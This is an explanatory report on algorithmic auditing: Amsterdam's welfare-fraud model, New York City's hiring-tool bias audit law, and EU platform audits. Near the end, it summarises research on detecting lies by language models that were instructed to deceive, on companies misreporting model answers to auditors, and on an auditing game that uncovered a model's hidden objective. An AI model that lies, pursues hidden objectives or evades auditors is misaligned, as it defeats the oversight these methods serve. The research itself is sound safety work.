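It would be useful to run the original model on the pilot's applications. If it also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, reweighting could not be the whole explanation. But the test would be imperfect, because pilot staff had mainly checked the applications that the reweighted model flagged. Lighthouse Reports says the model's decline is difficult to attribute, and the published evidence does not favour any one of these causes.

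### Tests that the city ran for the journalists

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents in January 2023 and, to its surprise, received them at once. But European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The journalists instead sent their own tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first remote access of its kind that the organization knows of.

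The totals were counts of right and wrong decisions, like those in the table of 1,000 benefit claims. They covered the training, trial and pilot data and both versions of the model. The counts were broken down by gender, three age cutoffs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. The journalists could calculate all four measures from these counts, which they had not been able to do in Rotterdam.

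The main weakness is that the audited organisation produces the evidence. Amsterdam could have altered the numbers, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this and found that they largely matched the city's internal reports. Ordinary mistakes were a more concrete problem. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings stayed the same.

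Totals also limit what an auditor can discover. The journalists could not search individual records for unexpected patterns, the way the radiologist searched the hip-fracture images. They also could not test de Zwart's warning about migrant women, because the counts divided applicants by only one characteristic at a time. They could have requested counts for combinations of characteristics, but some groups in a pilot of 1,582 people would have been very small.

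An auditor could rely less on trusting the city by having it store a sealed copy of the data before it sees the tests, or by asking an independent body such as the city's audit office to run the code. Remote access could be valuable even without these safeguards. Galdón-Clavell notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use remain comparatively rare, and privacy law is a common obstacle. But the arrangement takes time and works only if the organisation is willing to cooperate. Amsterdam was confident in its model when it agreed to share the code.

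### Whether the city should have built it

Officials presented the plan for Smart Check in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. Because of the committee's criticism, they used fewer inputs and left out age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the committee with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. But in March 2022, before anyone had measured the model's bias, the committee wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and the city continued it anyway.

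The committee argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The pilot's numbers support this. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent, so even if the model had caught them all, nearly nine in ten of the applications it flagged would not have been fraudulent. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. That is a good reason to check applications for errors, but not necessarily to subject applicants to fraud investigators.

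The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, made a broader version of this objection in 2023, mainly about technology companies. It argues that technical audits treat bias as a defect that engineers can remove, and so distract from more basic questions. It quotes two critics who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" It also warns that calls for public participation leave much of the work of holding organisations to account to the people with the fewest resources. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients spent six months reviewing a plan, and officials then pursued it against their advice.

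Elected politicians had even less say. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide. She thinks the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

A court can consider such questions without measuring error rates. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Çapkurt explains that the law did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher fraud risk, and that people did not learn that the system had processed their data. Smart Check was more open than SyRI and left staff more discretion. Çapkurt still argues that public bodies need a sufficiently precise legal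 basis for risk profiling, which a bias test cannot provide.

The pilot complicates AI Now's objection, because the bias tests led the city to stop the model and the Participation Council's letter had not. The city ignored the letter for 20 months, then stopped within months of the pilot's results. But it stopped only because the model failed the tests. If the tests had shown equal results across groups, officials would probably have gone ahead without answering the committee's question.

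The city defended the attempt by comparing the model with its existing process. Its executive argued in October 2023 that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than staff, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. Tests of Smart Check had shown such bias among the caseworkers, who took over again when the pilot ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said of ending the pilot, "It is a decision to go back to the analog process". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the committee had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

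After the project ended, Amsterdam was still preparing two ways to examine its caseworkers. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter from 2024, Groot Wassink described a planned pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The random checks would provide the evidence that both Dutch cities' training data mostly lacked. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

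## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of their hiring software tested for bias every year and to publish the figures. Employers can keep using the software whatever the figures are, whereas Amsterdam, which chose to test its welfare model for bias, dropped the model over the results. New York's City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial software.

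### Who has to do what

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains its scope in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to assess candidates for a job or a promotion. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law covers screening, so it applies to a tool that helps decide who gets an interview even if a manager makes the final choice. It doesn't apply to a tool that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

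New York City's *§ 5-300 Definitions* further limits the law to software in which a computer at least partly selects the inputs or decides how much weight each one gets. This wording fits an ordinary regression model, although Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) say in *Auditing Work* that it leaves only deep learning, the method behind large neural networks. The definition excludes a scoring formula whose weights someone set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

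The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. It does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An independent auditor must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve or license auditors. Its definition of independence doesn't cover the auditor's fee, so the employer or vendor can pay for the audit, as Pymetrics did.

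The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualities it assesses. The notice only has to explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, and Wright and colleagues point out that an employer doesn't have to offer a human alternative unless another law requires one. This conflicts with Groves and colleagues, who write that applicants can opt out in favour of a human decision.

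New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties* sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use of a hiring tool counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but the true maximum is probably higher because each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation.

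### The impact ratio

The auditor has to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool makes yes-or-no selections, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 applicants in one group and 45 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.225, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75.

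If the tool gives scores, the auditor first calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. Then

impact ratio = scoring rate of a group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group.

Suppose a tool scores 600 applicants, 400 from one group and 200 from another. The 300 who score above the median include 210 from the first group and 90 from the second. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median, so the rates are 0.525 and 0.45, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.86.

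Few employers interview half of their applicants. If this employer interviews only the top 60, and 50 of them come from the larger group and 10 from the smaller, the selection rates are 12.5% and 5%. The ratio of these rates is 0.40, but the audit would still report 0.86. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

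Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.75 has no consequences under it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and an employer that falls short of the federal four-fifths rule may have to justify its selection procedure. But a ratio above or below 0.80 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. In the example, selecting three more people from the smaller group would have raised the ratio to 0.80. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in 20.

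The ratio covers only a small part of the chain. It doesn't show whether the people the tool selects do the job better than those it rejects, a question the Pymetrics audit also left out. The law requires no figures on age, disability or pregnancy, and doesn't require the auditor to examine the employer's own threshold or what recruiters do with the scores. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

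An audit can combine data from many employers, which can obscure even the employer's own selections. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers can have hired for different types of jobs, and the table shows how combining two jobs can hide a large disparity in each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
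|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Office job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues for calculating the ratio separately for each position, as American employment standards already do. It notes that this may contradict the city's guidance, whose worked example appears to combine data across positions and employers.

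### Employers who published nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
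| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, but the researchers had deliberately added to the list employers whose audits they had found that summer. The 5% share of employers with a published audit may therefore be higher than the share among similar employers in general. But the students could have overlooked documents, and they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

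These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, or might be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

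Employers can often conclude that they are exempt, because the law's definition of a covered tool depends on how they use it. Suppose one company bases 40% of a candidate's total on a tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on an interview. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. A second company uses the same software but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Unless the score can overrule the rest, the second company needs no audit, although the tool may have just as much influence on who gets the job. If candidates' experience and interviews are mostly similar, the score will still determine who ranks highest. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

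Groves and colleagues trace this loophole to industry lobbying, which they say narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, and analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves. Their sample also lacks some firms that had published audits, because not every auditor agreed to an interview.

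Employers also have a reason to hide a bad audit. Publishing a ratio below 0.80 could give evidence to a regulator or to rejected applicants who sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 ratios were that low. The researchers also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. These findings are consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, but do not prove that they did.

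Wright and colleagues would close the loophole by applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest requiring employers to publish comparable figures for their human reviewers. Without those figures, an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a recruiter would be fairer.

### Evidence split between vendor and employer

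Most employers rent their tools from vendors. The vendor has the model, its training data and often scores from many customers. The employer knows which threshold it set, how much weight it gave the score and whom it hired. An auditor working for the employer may not be able to see how the tool works, and one working for the vendor may not know how a particular employer uses it.

The law holds only the employer liable if no audit is done, though the vendor may commission one. Groves and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not most software companies, which are usually based elsewhere. In the interviews, auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. An employer whose vendor won't cooperate can stop using the tool, but the law gives the city no power to make the vendor open its records.

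This problem is worse because many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and the department forbids auditors to infer either from names or other data. If an employer has too little data, the auditor can use other employers' data or *test data*, meaning any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool. The city has set no standards for test data.

### What the published audits contain

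Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of individual tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software would fall under the law.

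| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| Date of the tool's first use could not be found | 86% |
| Sex or ethnicity unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| Job or position could not be identified | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.80 | 53% |

The last row can be consistent with the 9 low ratios out of 386 that Wright and colleagues found, because one audit contains many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex.

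A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law defines the ratio by comparison with the group with the highest selection rate. These auditors had used a different group as the baseline, often because they disagreed about which groups to include. Using a different baseline can hide a disparity. If the earlier example had a third, very small group with a selection rate of 0.40, the group with a rate of 0.225 would have a ratio of 0.56, but an auditor who left out the small group would report 0.75.

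The city's rules also allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. Results for small groups are unreliable, but a tool could disadvantage these groups for years without any audit reporting it. Combining several years of data would help, provided the tool had not changed.

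Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing information could change a result. If *x* applicants did not give their ethnicity, all of them might belong to the same group, and the tool might have rejected or selected every one. The true selection rate of that group therefore lies between

selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*).

Suppose another 100 applicants in the example had not stated their group. The smaller group's rate could then be anywhere from 45 ÷ 300 = 15% to 145 ÷ 300 = 48%. Dividing by the larger group's 30% gives a ratio between 0.50 and 1.61. By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80.

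The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share of ratios that could be below 0.80 fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range further by publishing the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, which the law doesn't require.

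Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another audit every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such results can't be used to judge how a tool treats real people. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in reports from different employers that used HireVue's software, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and thought the figures likely came from the same analysis. The rules may allow this, but a reader can't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

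The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool and so no longer needed an audit. Employers often posted new reports at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and want employers to register an audit with the city before they start using a tool.

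Despite these faults, the law has made public some evidence that companies would probably have kept private. It may also have changed some employers' practices. One company told Wright and colleagues that it complies by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law's most promising effect is that it makes employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

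### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a report on the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

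The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department's review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply. It could not have included an employer that used a tool and published nothing, which would be a more serious violation.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but few people complained. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants would have trouble knowing what to report, since the violation may be that an employer used a tool without telling anyone. Applicants who suspect that a tool discriminates have to go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights.

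The Comptroller found that the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, contrary to what Wright and colleagues had written, but that the department rarely does so. The department also made little use of its own investigation workbook or of the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge the audits.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to improve how it handles complaints, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more often. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why it receives so few complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller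 had identified. The changes could improve how the department handles the cases it receives, but they do little about employers that publish nothing.

DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement to follow. In an August 2026 legal briefing, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development concerning the law. The New York City Council has since ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees, through *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

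### An audit against fixed criteria

Lam and colleagues had tried to make audits more consistent before the Comptroller examined them. Their *criterion audit* breaks a law or standard into conditions that an auditor can check from evidence, and a system complies only if it meets all of them. For New York's law, one condition might be that someone calculated a ratio for every group that makes up more than 2% of the data, and another that the group with the highest selection rate was the baseline. An auditor who checked those two conditions would have caught some of the faults that Gerchick and colleagues found.

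The method requires that the criteria be public, that the audit measure compliance with a specific law or standard, that auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and that at least some of the results be public. The last two requirements depend on institutions that hardly exist yet, since New York City has no approved auditors and no central archive.

Auditors can apply the criteria through direct assessment, in which they test the tool themselves, or through indirect verification. In indirect verification, the company runs the tests and submits documents, and the auditors check whether the work meets the criteria. Lam and colleagues designed their procedure for New York around indirect verification. They argue that it is more efficient when a company already has an internal audit team, and that auditors may be more impartial about tests they did not run. They acknowledge that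 direct assessment may offer better protection against rubber-stamping.

A company can make its tool look better by choosing which data to submit. A vendor with 50 customers, for example, could submit records from only the ten with the best ratios. The calculations could all be correct, and the auditor would notice the omission only if the criteria required a full customer list and a way to verify it. Indirect verification therefore needs criteria for how the company chose its data as well as for its arithmetic.

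A clear verdict can also mislead. Because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, a tool with a ratio of 0.50 could pass an audit of whether the company complied with the law. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools had "passed" its standards even when the sex or ethnicity of most applicants was unknown, and found no published audit in which it failed a tool. They still support verdicts, provided that public guidelines specify how an auditor reaches one. Lam and most of the co-authors work at BABL AI, which produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, so their proposal would also set the terms of a service that their firm sells.

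### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger powers than New York's law does. Article 37 requires each very large online platform or search engine (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to adopt their recommendations or explain why it will not. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

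The companies also have less room to decide that they are exempt, because the Commission designates them by size. The audits cover far more than one ratio, since they examine whether a company has met its duties under the Act. One duty is to assess the risks that its services, including its algorithms, pose to areas such as fundamental rights, elections and public health (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*). The Act also lets approved researchers request data to study these risks, so outsiders other than the auditors a company pays can examine it.

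A broad mandate makes it harder to say what counts as a good audit. An auditor in New York can at least check a calculation, but no formula shows whether a video platform has adequately assessed its effect on an election. Terzis and colleagues note that the Act requires companies to assess their algorithms but doesn't prescribe a method. They warn that traditional auditing firms may fill this gap with standard routines, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could further weaken the work. A right to enter the premises is of limited use to auditors who lack the time and technical skill to examine what they find.

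## An experiment on how much access, data and computing power auditors need

Large platforms in the European Union have to give their auditors all relevant data, but most auditors get only the access a company chooses to offer. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor can't try every input, so she has to guess which ones will cause problems and can easily miss unusual failures. She also can't tell whether a chatbot refused a request because of the model itself or because of a separate filter.

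With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. She can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether a dangerous ability remains after the developer tried to remove it. White-box access can also provide stronger evidence that a failure doesn't occur. For example, queries can uncover cases in which a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics, but they can't rule out others. Finding no information about the user's politics in the model's internal calculations would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this.

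In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Developers can get quite different models from the same training data and procedure, so an auditor who has studied both still doesn't know how the finished model behaves. With black-box access, the auditor can query the finished model and repeat the same test after the developer redesigns it. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. They accept that queries can't show what the developers intended, which may matter in court. The two positions are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is over how much further access is worthwhile.

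Companies resist further access because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. California's privacy law, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets under its rules on risk assessments. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They suggest that companies run an auditor's analyses on company servers, so that she can't copy the model, or let her work in a secure room on their premises. On-site inspection already happens in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

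### A trained network in place of an auditor

Earlier studies mostly examined access, data or computing power separately. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together. Two years earlier, Cen had defended black-box access as a minimum.

The researchers replaced the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer's output is the answer. The probe receives what an auditor would receive from the audited model and returns a finding, such as an estimate of the gap between two groups. The researchers knew the correct finding in every case, so they could train the probe on some cases and score it on others.

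At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the numerical scores or probabilities behind that answer. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, which lie between its input and output, starting with those closest to the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

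They trained and scored probes 64 times for each combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time. They then plotted two resources at a time and drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. A sloping curve means an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of the other, while a curve parallel to an axis means that more of that axis's resource does not improve the audit. With the language model Llama, for instance, a probe that saw only the text of replies needed 3,000 replies to detect lies about as well as a probe that also saw word probabilities did with 1,000.

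| | Fairness gap | Misreported answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of audit quality | Average error of the estimate | AUC | AUC |
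| What helped most | Data and probe size | Access | Access, up to the first hidden layer added |

### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Under statistical parity, which the journalists tested in Rotterdam, this gap is zero. The audited models were classifiers that sorted cases into two classes. The researchers trained them on artificial data with five inputs, one of them the person's group. To produce a wide range of gaps, they penalised gaps during the training of some classifiers and rewarded gaps during the training of others. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others.

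For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access is plausible because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so information from the hidden layers adds little. A larger probe may not help in real audits, since the probe had to learn a calculation that an auditor can do by subtracting one average from another.

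Ordinary statistics show why data matters so much. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of 400 men and 24% of 400 women, a gap of 6 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that gap is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 400) = 0.061, or about 6 points.

The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12 points. With 4,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as much data cuts it only to about a third.

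| People per group | Margin on the 6-point gap | Plausible range of the gap | Plausible range of the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points | −11 to 23 points | 0.42 to 1.53 |
| 400 | 6 points | 0 to 12 points | 0.64 to 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 2 points | 4 to 8 points | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The first row uses the experiment's largest sample size, 100 queries split evenly between two groups. In this example the impact ratio is 0.80, the four-fifths benchmark. Even with 8,000 applicants, an auditor could not tell whether the tool's true ratio was above or below that benchmark. New York City's rules require enough past data for a "statistically significant" audit of a hiring tool, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify how to judge whether there is enough.

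An auditor with the hiring tool's complete code and parameters would face the same margin, because the number of real applicants would not change. She could run invented applicants through the tool, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled the real ones.

### Detecting misreported answers

An auditor who gets a model's answers through the company that runs it has to trust that they are genuine. In the second task, the probe had to decide whether a reported answer was really the model's answer to the query. The researchers trained probes on about 1,050 classifiers and tested them on about 240 others.

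Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the AUC by 0.08. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06 and the one closest to the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier. Increasing the size of the probes rarely helped, except among the very smallest ones.

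These findings qualify Cen and Alur's earlier argument that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is true only if the answers reach the auditor unaltered. The journalists who investigated Amsterdam's welfare model could not be sure of this, because city officials ran their tests. One safeguard is access to the model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues expect that a developer would find it harder to falsify many layers consistently than to falsify a single answer. An auditor could also compare the reported answers with those that ordinary users receive.

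### Detecting lies by language models

For the third task, the researchers used Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. They chose versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, sometimes under instructions to answer truthfully and sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction.

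| What the probe could see | AUC with 100 replies | AUC with 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These figures are averages over the four models for the largest probe. Almost all the benefit of white-box access came from the first hidden layer. 100 replies with that layer gave a higher average AUC than 3,000 without it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the average AUC.

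The models differed in how far data could replace access. On Mistral, 3,000 replies with word probabilities were about as useful as 180 replies with both word probabilities and access to one hidden layer. On Llama, even 3,000 replies with word probabilities were less useful than 100 that also came with access to a hidden layer. A law that set one level of access for all language models would give some auditors more than they need and others too little.

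The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. In one test, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and in a third it described its own character falsely. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance.

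More training data made this slightly worse on average for probes that saw hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these probes may partly have learned to recognise that someone had instructed the model to lie. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so she could expect a figure closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

### Small models and known answers

The first two tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and Goyal and colleagues warn that their three tasks do not represent audits in general. The results depend on the probes they tried, and a better design might get more out of the same resources. In the lie task, logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes. The published curves somewhat overstate what an auditor could achieve, because they use the best of the 64 runs as measured on the test data, and a real auditor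 could not see the correct answers before choosing a method.

A bigger difference from real audits is that the researchers had those answers at all. They could measure the true gap in every classifier and train the probe on more than a thousand examples. Auditors of a welfare model usually have one model and unreliable records of who broke the rules. Access to hidden layers or extra queries would not correct those records.

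The experiment also tested access only as far as the hidden layers, not what an auditor gains from documents, logs, staff or training data. Goyal and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights (its parameters) and its training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to an API (a channel for sending queries and receiving outputs) did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which one mattered. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which white-box methods of detecting deception did only slightly better than black-box ones.

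They conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This could make negotiations easier. A company that refuses to open its model for a fairness audit could offer more queries instead, without making the result much worse. The same offer would not help an auditor who suspects that the company is misreporting its model's answers.

### Audits without the maker's consent

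Auditors can study a deployed system even if the company has turned them away. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes seven methods for doing this.

| Method | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads code that is public or that a company had to disclose | Such code is rare and doesn't reveal effects on people |
| Scraping | Sends a website many queries and saves the results | It may be illegal or break the site's terms |
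| Test accounts | Creates fake users with different habits and compares what they see | The site may notice, and the accounts lack real users' browsing data |
| Donated data | Asks users to share records of their normal use | Volunteers may not be typical users |
| Staged use | Has real people use the system in a prescribed way | It is hard to do on a large scale |
| Comparison with outcomes | Checks a system's scores against what happened | Few organisations publish the scores |
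| Interviews | Asks affected people about their experience | They may not show whether the system itself is biased |

Eticas Foundation studied TikTok around the American midterm elections of 2022 with nine test accounts. The accounts simulated users with favourable, hostile or neutral attitudes to migration in cities with different political leanings. A program watched, liked and shared videos for each account, and Eticas analysed 1,620 videos that TikTok then recommended. The recommendations varied little between accounts and contained almost no political discussion of migration. Nine accounts are a small sample, and the large number of videos doesn't make up for it, because all the videos recommended to one account depend on that account's history.

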